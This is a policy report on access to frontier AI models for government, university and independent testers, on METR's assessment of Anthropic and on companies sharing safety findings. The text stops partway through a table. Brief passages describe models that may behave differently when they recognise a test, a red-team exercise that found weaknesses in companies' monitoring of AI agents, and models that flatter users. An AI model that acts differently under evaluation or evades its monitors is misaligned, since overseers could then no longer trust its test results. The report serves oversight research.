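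The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which do research for the government under long-term agreements. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

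These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial stake in whether a model crosses the threshold. They are less independent of the NSA, which is part of the department that would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. The centres could probably catch technical mistakes, but they would be a weaker check on political pressure.

Outside assessment would also take time and money. The federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. But an assessment that takes one to two weeks and starts after the NSA has finished would use between a quarter and a half of a 30-day window. The assessors could save most of that time by testing alongside the NSA. They could also examine the benchmark between releases, when no company is waiting for an answer.

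### The September 2026 dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI for testing. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was limited to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office responded that UK AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic".

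*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a growing protectionist trend among American developers. At first, though, only Anthropic seemed to have withheld access. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI rates as "critical", in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The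 official added that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, either US testers finished with Astra before UK AISI received it, or the government did not apply the policy consistently.

The request also affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

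The British government responded mainly by lobbying in private. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after behind-the-scenes work by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the report, which said that UK AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that the White House and the two companies named in the original request did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

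Narayan was due to argue in a speech in London the next day that developers must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. The planned measures included stricter duties for operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, more help for businesses facing AI-enabled attacks, and the use of frontier AI to defend government departments. None of these measures would give UK AISI a right to test models, though they may make Britain safer.

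*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The date of the request is unclear, but the gap in access was probably longer, because Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph reported the reversal.

Even 17 days is longer than the one to two weeks that METR gives as the minimum for an evaluation. If a tester loses the first 17 days of a 30-day window, the remaining 13 are enough for a quick evaluation but leave little or no time for fixes and a retest. If the US government uses its full 30 days before anyone else may start, UK AISI gets no time before the release to trusted partners.

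The delay matters mainly because it pushes testing past the release. UK AISI could use Opus 5.5 after its launch, as any customer could, but by then the developer had already decided to release it. UK AISI could also study Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1, but the filters would interfere with tests of the hacking abilities that worried both governments. The delay hardly affects how up to date the evidence is, because at a doubling time of 110 days, the time horizons of leading models grow by about 11% in 17 days.

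Putting American security first is a good argument for delaying a model's release to customers, because defenders can use the time to repair weaknesses before attackers get the model. It is a weaker argument for delaying access for an allied tester, who could help find those weaknesses. Each extra organisation with access adds some risk of theft. But excluding British testers would not fix the companies' own security, which Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, says would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

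### Voluntary access or a legal right

Voluntary access is quick to arrange. CAISI announced three new agreements in one day, whereas major legislation usually takes years. The parties can also change the terms as models and tests change, and a willing developer may offer help that no law requires, such as advice on getting the best performance from its model. But either side can withdraw. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers refuse to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks.

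UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this. Britain could threaten by law to keep untested models off its market. That would work well against a reluctant company, but in September the companies' own government was the obstacle. If British law required a developer to share a model and the US government told it not to, the developer would probably obey the US government and delay its British launch.

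The US government can do more than make requests of developers. In June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led the company to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

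The American scheme is less voluntary than it looks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned in June that the order's review periods and lists of trusted partners could become obligations in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was running a "soft compliance" system, in which a company has no room to refuse once officials decide that its model threatens national security. The developer has to cooperate, but no statute defines what the government may demand or how long the review may last. A law could limit the government's powers as well as the companies' freedom. Some bills in Congress would go further and put government evaluators inside AI companies, a more formal version of the access that Anthropic has voluntarily given METR.

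In the short term, an understanding with the US government would probably be more useful to Britain than a new law. The most important thing to agree on would be that both countries test at the same time, so that American testing does not use up the time Britain has before release. Their institutes did this in 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. A law would still be useful if a company itself chose to refuse testing, and the government could start work on one while the voluntary arrangements continue.

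An organiser who has to rely on a voluntary agreement can make it harder to abandon. The agreement should specify the version of the model and a test period of at least two weeks, with further time for a retest. It should require notice before either side withdraws, and state what happens if another government objects. If the test before release does not take place, the agreement should give the tester a version with reduced safeguards after release. These terms would not bind a government determined to stop the exchange, but they would prevent access from lapsing unnoticed.

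### Sharing tests between institutes

An institute that loses access to a model can still learn about it if another institute runs a comparable test and shares the results. UK AISI's Inspect, a free, open-source framework for evaluations, makes this easier. A test written in Inspect specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use and how the software marks the answers. Another institute can run the same test on a different model without rebuilding it from a written description. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the United States. They suggest it could also become the standard tool for companies and private testing firms, which would lower the cost of entering the field.

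An error in a shared test can mislead everyone who uses it, and publishing the questions risks contamination. Institutes can publish the testing software and method but share the most sensitive questions only with one another. They also need some independently built tests to catch errors in the shared ones.

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to UK AISI, often with British help. Several belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers led the network's first joint exercise, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Unreleased models are harder to test jointly, because each institute needs the developer's consent and may receive a different version, whereas any institute can run an identical copy of an open-weight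 model without permission.

Joint work can therefore only partly make up for an institute's lost access. If CAISI had run an Inspect test on Mythos 5.1 and sent the scores to London, UK AISI could have compared them with its own results for earlier models, but it could not have followed up a surprising result by trying a new attack. The NSA's benchmark is even harder to share because it is classified, so British testers would need permission to see both the questions and the scores.

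## Giving university and independent researchers access to current models

Government institutes can bargain for early access because companies want good relations with the state. University groups have much less to offer, so they usually study frontier models through the same interface as paying customers. This is enough for some questions, but others can't be studied that way at all. Researchers should therefore work out the least access that would answer their question and ask for that, since a small request is easier for a company to grant.

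### What each level of access shows

Each level of access would help in a different way to settle the dispute between UK AISI and Anthropic over whether newer models behave better or just recognize when they are being tested.

A researcher with an ordinary account can give a model the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real work. If the model behaves worse when the task looks real, it probably treats tests differently. But the researcher cannot see why, and the company may change the model or its filters during the study.

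A researcher interface removes some of these limits. The company might supply a version without safeguards, promise to keep one version available, or reveal the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Researchers could search that text for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

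With access to a model's internals, researchers can run a more direct experiment. They can look for a pattern of activity that appears when the model is being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model then behaves worse. Anyone with enough computing power can try this on an open-weight model.

Training data could show whether a model was trained on tests like the ones researchers give it, and usage data could show how it behaves with customers who are not testing it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists user logs, incident reports and the data used to adjust models among the evidence that only companies hold. Companies do not see all usage either. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for analysing conversations while protecting privacy, covered the company's consumer app but not the business traffic that reached its models through other companies'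 software.

Staff can explain what they tried, which results they distrust and how they reached a decision. Their impressions are weaker evidence of an effect's size. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

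The times in the following table are rough planning estimates, not published waiting times.

| Access | What a researcher can establish | Who grants it | Time to arrange | What the company can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves | The company, automatically | Minutes | The account or the model version |
| Researcher interface | What the model can do without some safeguards, and how it reasons in writing | The company's research or safety staff | Weeks to months | All access, unless a contract prevents it |
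| Internals of an open-weight model | What inside the model causes a behaviour | The developer, through a public licence | Days, if computers are available | Future versions, but not downloaded copies |
| Internals of a closed model | The same, for a current frontier model | Senior management | Months | All access |
| Training and usage data | What the model learned from, and what happens in real use | Senior management, with legal and privacy staff | Months | New data and permission to publish |
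| Staff interviews and internal documents | How the company interprets evidence and makes decisions | Senior management | Weeks to months | Further interviews and permission to publish |

Deeper access also makes researchers a more attractive target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Many university laboratories would struggle to do the same. Their researchers could instead work in an AI company's offices on its equipment, as METR staff have done at Anthropic, though this gives the company more control over what they see and take away.

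### What universities and companies study

Strauss and colleagues looked for signs that unequal access affects which questions get studied. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers' authors worked at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). The papers came from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided credit for shared papers, so a company that employed two of a paper's four authors received half the paper and half its citations.

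The universities published 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies 1,527. The companies' papers were cited an average of 78 times each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' most influential safety work was on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

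The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and failures. Only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers matched.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 |

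None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although the chatbot company Character.AI already faced lawsuits about teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to its characters.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, a preoccupation with existential risk, and outsiders' lack of data about real use. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it. Universities have no chatbot to protect from bad publicity, yet their share of papers on these topics was only two percentage points higher. Lack of data could explain this, but so could academics' choice of topics.

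The study counts only published work, so it cannot show whether a company is ignoring a problem or studying it privately. This matters because publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding research for competitive reasons. The sample also leaves out government institutes, Chinese developers, universities outside the United States, and independent groups such as METR. The keyword search is crude, since a paper on dangerous advice about drugs might use none of the search's medical terms, which included "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance".

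Some of the numbers are also questionable. The database was missing about 13,000 citations for an OpenAI paper, which would have raised the company's total by roughly three quarters. The company and university totals add up to 8,261 papers, not 9,439, although the safety papers do add up to 1,178. The broad contrast between the two groups is more reliable than any single figure. It describes research up to March 2025, before the companies released any of the models now at the frontier.

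### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers who cannot get access through a company can study an open-weight model instead. UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skills. If their time horizons trail by the same amount and horizons double every 3.6 months, the best closed models' horizons are about two to four times as long. A study that takes six months would then describe abilities that closed models had 10 to 13 months before it was published, and horizons would grow 7- to 12-fold in that time.

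Research on methods and causes is usually still useful after the delay. If filtering the training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model, the same technique is worth trying on a stronger one. A new way to detect deception or a new attack on a model's training to refuse is also worth trying on stronger models. These results still need to be checked on a current model, because a technique can stop working as models improve. A clear advantage of open-weight models is that another group can repeat the experiment years later on an identical copy, whereas METR could not re-measure some closed models in January 2026 because they were no longer available.

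Researchers cannot use an open-weight model to find out what the strongest closed model can do today, or how well it recognises when it is being tested. They can also learn little from it about a company's filters and monitoring, because these run on the company's servers. To study how a particular product affects its users, they need data from that product.

For some questions, open-weight models are the right ones to study, even when researchers have access to closed models. Criminals can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and keep using it whatever the developer does later, so defenders must expect criminals to have at least that model's abilities.

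A university group can develop a test on an open-weight model and then ask a company for a few days of access to its current one. The company has to approve only a finished test, and the researchers do not waste scarce access time fixing their software. The company could also run the test itself, which is faster, but then outsiders have to trust that it used the right model and reported every result.

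### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most extensive recent example of outside access was METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which could not be measured by studying open-weight models. METR published the study on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's longer list of the data, which includes measurements from different stages of training, scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

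METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

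The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks were also close to saturation, and METR was unsure how far the scores reflected ability outside well-specified tasks.

Access to unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz points out that data from the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. That explanation fails once the internal models are included. METR could also investigate causes. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions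 to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

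Anthropic's concern that the confidential details could speed up other developers' work is serious, because rivals could copy whatever had sped up its own research. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Earlier redactions did less damage. In March, METR (2026) examined five redacted passages in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that publishing them would not have helped the public much.

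Midway through the investigation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic did not suppress a known result, but the decision left an important question unanswered.

METR compared the private evidence with Anthropic's public statement from August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. Outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was to two without the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),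 METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra thought, based on the public evidence, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

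Earlier that week, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR may not have changed the company's mind, since Anthropic had the same data and had already signalled that the announcement might be near. But METR had been working in Anthropic's offices since August, and the company must have seen the findings before publication to redact them, so METR may have influenced the earlier filing as well.

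### Working with companies without depending on them

Some research is possible only with a company's help. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week exercise in which a METR employee attacked Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, later did the same at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. No university group could have found these problems through a public interface, and the companies could act on them immediately.

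A company that controls access can influence research without altering the results. Researchers may avoid a subject because they expect the company to refuse them access, or soften a criticism because they want access again. METR acknowledged this pressure when it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Free computing creates a similar dependence. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that refusing cash means little if an evaluator accepts tokens worth a lot of money. The effect may be stronger for a university laboratory, because one company's credits can determine which models it studies and how large an experiment it can run.

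Transformer reports that the average stipend for a computer science PhD student is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. This gives students good reason to choose topics that companies value, and universities lose people who could supervise the next generation. Strauss and colleagues found that researchers also move back from companies to universities, bringing knowledge of how frontier models work. Hiring creates the greatest risk of bias when someone is assessing a possible employer. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict.

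Companies often want to review a paper before publication. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting customers' data, but reviewers may also protect the company's image. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's papers for unflattering implications. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that some colleagues stopped proposing projects they expected the company to block. This is one anonymous account of how a company treated its own staff, so it is weak evidence of how companies treat outside partners. But Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships typically restrict access and require the company's approval to publish.

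Gyges thinks METR is disqualified as a check on Anthropic because it has only about 35 employees, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end its access. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that those supervisors answer to the government and a bank cannot send them away.

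The criticism is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic, but it is less convincing about METR's willingness to criticise. METR rejected the reasoning in one Anthropic report in May and challenged another in November, when it also told readers how much evidence was missing. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments, so it probably does not need any one company's tokens to survive. This money does not remove the social ties or help a smaller group that has no other way to pay for computing.

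Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and set out conditions for evaluators, including holding no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees have desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still demand redactions. Having several evaluators makes it harder for the company to silence all of them, but it still chooses who they are.

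A university can best protect itself in the contract, before there are results to dispute. The contract should give researchers the right to publish and give the company a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to request redactions for listed reasons. Researchers should be free to report how much the company removed, why, and which questions it withdrew. Redactions that protect a competitive advantage could expire after a year, when much of that advantage will be gone. For the most sensitive material, a government institute could read the full version and confirm that the public conclusions match it. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the unredacted assessment of Anthropic.

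Pooled funding would reduce researchers' dependence on any one company. AI companies could pay into a fund for computing credits, modelled on the Health Effects Institute, and let a board without company employees distribute the credits. Researchers could then criticise one contributor without losing their credits.

### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Researchers who use an ordinary account need no contract, but they have less protection. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, they have to ask it for that help. To the company, this looks like an attack. It may break the terms of use, and the company could close the account or threaten to sue.

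A legal "safe harbour" protects people who follow certain rules from punishment for an activity that would otherwise be risky. Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI testing in 2024, and Strauss and colleagues support the idea. A workable version would require researchers to avoid other people's data, do no more than they need to demonstrate a flaw, and give the company time to fix it. In return, the company would promise not to sue them or close their accounts. The promise about accounts is important because a company can easily close one without going to court, which ends the study immediately. A company could still suspend an account during an apparent attack, as long as it quickly restored access for a researcher who had followed the rules.

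A safe harbour protects researchers' existing access but doesn't expand it. Strauss and colleagues therefore also propose a secure feed of data from high-risk uses of AI. Verified academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. The proposal is modelled on banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith.

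Companies would want similar protection, because logs that reveal harm could help someone sue them. The protection should cover sharing the logs but not the harm itself, or injured users could lose a fair claim. Strauss and colleagues expect the extra work for companies to be small because they already collect the data. That seems optimistic, because chatbot conversations contain medical and personal details that need protecting. The usual method is to add random noise to the data, which makes rare harms harder to find.

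### Why many safety researchers work outside universities

Better access for universities would not reach everyone who studies AI safety, because much of the field works in companies and non-profits, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Critics quoted by Transformer think the field has cut itself off. Many researchers know one another socially, publish on their own forums and depend on the same few donors. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

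Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, skip academic venues and rediscover existing methods. When researchers share work mainly within their own group, a few ideas can also attract most of the money and talent before anyone outside the group has tested them. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked non-academic safety researchers why they did not publish in the usual venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

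Safety researchers did not entirely choose to work apart from universities. Krueger says that until recently most academics dismissed research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Government funders had little interest in it, and universities could not provide enough computing power. Defenders of the separation doubt that academic review would add as much scrutiny as critics assume, since overworked reviewers in machine learning increasingly pass the job to ChatGPT. Safety forums are free to read and often host detailed technical arguments within days. The divide may be narrowing. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about 20-fold in three years.

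These replies are a good defence of fast publication, but they do not show that criticism from friends and colleagues is enough. Researchers can get outside criticism without waiting for a journal if they release enough of their work for strangers to check. METR did this with its time horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian and the blogger ErnestScribbler then reanalysed. A safety group could also pay a statistician or social scientist with no ties to the field to look for mistakes while the work is in progress.

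## Sharing findings and incidents between rival companies and with government

A trick that gets round one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. The company that discovers it could protect its rivals' customers by passing it on, but doing so would use staff time, risk bad publicity and give away the results of its own research. Governments face a similar problem in learning about accidents, because the company that knows most about an accident is usually the one that caused it and may be reluctant to report it.

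### Why rivals share too little

A simple game shows the difficulty. Two companies each have a safety finding that the other lacks, and each must decide whether to share it. Sharing lowers a company's payoff by 2 and raises its rival's by 5, in arbitrary units. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the rival's follow the same pattern.

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | 3 | −2 |
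| Company withholds | 5 | 0 |

Withholding leaves the company better off by 2 whatever the rival does. Two self-interested companies will therefore both withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had shared.

A penalty of more than 2 for withholding makes sharing the better choice. With a penalty of 3, a company that withholds gets 2 if its rival shares and −3 if it does not, compared with 3 and −2 for sharing. But the penalty can only be applied if someone notices that the company withheld. If only a quarter of withheld findings are discovered, the penalty has to be above 8 to have the same effect.

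Companies can also enforce sharing themselves, because they face the same choice again and again. Suppose each company shares until the other withholds, and then never shares again. Let δ be the value a company places on the next round relative to the present one. Sharing for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Withholding brings 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when:

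3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, so δ ≥ 0.4

The threat of ending cooperation therefore works if each company values the next round at least 40% as much as the present one. This again assumes that companies can see what their rivals withhold. If companies detect withholding with probability q, the condition becomes δ ≥ 2/(2 + 3q), where δ is the value of the next round relative to the present one. When q is one quarter, companies need to value the next round at least about 73% as much as the present one.

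The two companies in the game are equals, unlike most real rivals. A leading company that gains only 1 from what it learns in each exchange and still loses 2 by sharing is worse off, so a threat to end the exchange gives it no reason to share. A company that expects to win the race outright, or to run out of money, also has little reason to care about the next round. Even two equal and patient companies may never start sharing, because if each expects the other to withhold, withholding is the best choice for both.

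The game understates the incentive to share. A serious accident at one company could bring strict rules for all of them, so a company may gain by helping a rival avoid one. If that gain exceeds 2, sharing is the better choice even in a single round. The game also leaves out effects on the public, which matter for competition law because the threat that keeps companies sharing safety findings can just as easily keep them charging high prices.

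### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

American developers share information mainly through an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The forum's executive director listed six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The list does not include SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, or any Chinese developer.

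The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the arrangement as voluntary and limited to three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards. The second is threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", which include skills useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own.

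The forum added some detail in May 2026 with *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Recipients may use shared information only for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as designing evaluations or improving their safeguards. In the game, this rule reduces what a company loses by sharing, because a rival may not use the finding to build a better product.

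Much less is public about whether the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and improved safety protocols. It also says the agreement helped the forum develop guidance on questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Neither the update nor the forum's standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, gives the number of findings shared, the time they took to reach other members, or an example of a flaw fixed as a result.

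The agreement itself is not public. The forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* reports finding no information on how, or whether, the Frontier Model Forum would enforce it. The comment also suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers share a worrying result privately with other developers when they would not let them publish it.

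There is a good case for keeping the shared material secret, since attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks, but a much weaker one for hiding the totals. The forum could publish how many findings its members shared each quarter, how long after discovery they typically shared them, and how many repairs resulted. Outsiders could then judge whether members were cooperating in practice. Until it does, its statement that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" is an industry body's assessment of its own members.

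### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke invented facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. Every model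 except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

These scores are now only of historical interest, because both companies have replaced the models several times. They are also a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because each chose its own tests. But both companies published findings unflattering to themselves, and each learned how its models performed on tests its staff had not written. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives as one reason for joint testing that one company's tests can miss dangers that another's reveal.

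Mutual testing also solves part of the problem in the game, because a company can hide a finding for months, but its rival will notice immediately if it doesn't provide a model for testing. Two companies could repeat the exercise before every major release, although they would have to trust each other with unreleased products.

### Proposals for a neutral intermediary

A third party could receive findings from every company, remove the companies' names and pass on what the others need. NASA has done something similar for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and other staff report dangerous mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and it removes identifying details before sharing the lessons.

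Security specialists want more of this sharing in AI. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. They ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important way to improve AI security, behind only a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but the main recommendation, to create dedicated and trusted systems for sharing, would not obviously favour those companies.

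Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that could handle this sharing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch a safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

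American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Without such a law or oversight, a voluntary body run by three AI companies could not compel a fourth to join or easily punish one of its founders. It would be more credible if, like the Health Effects Institute, it had public money and an independent board.

### What competition law allows

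American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Felstead identifies four concerns about cooperation between AI companies: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and sharing commercially sensitive information. Courts almost automatically treat agreements to fix prices or divide up customers as illegal. They judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits for competition against its harms.

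A safety motive does not make an agreement between rival companies legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Courts could object to an agreement to slow down AI development for the same reason.

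The ratings in the next table are rough judgements based on these concerns.

| Exchange | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
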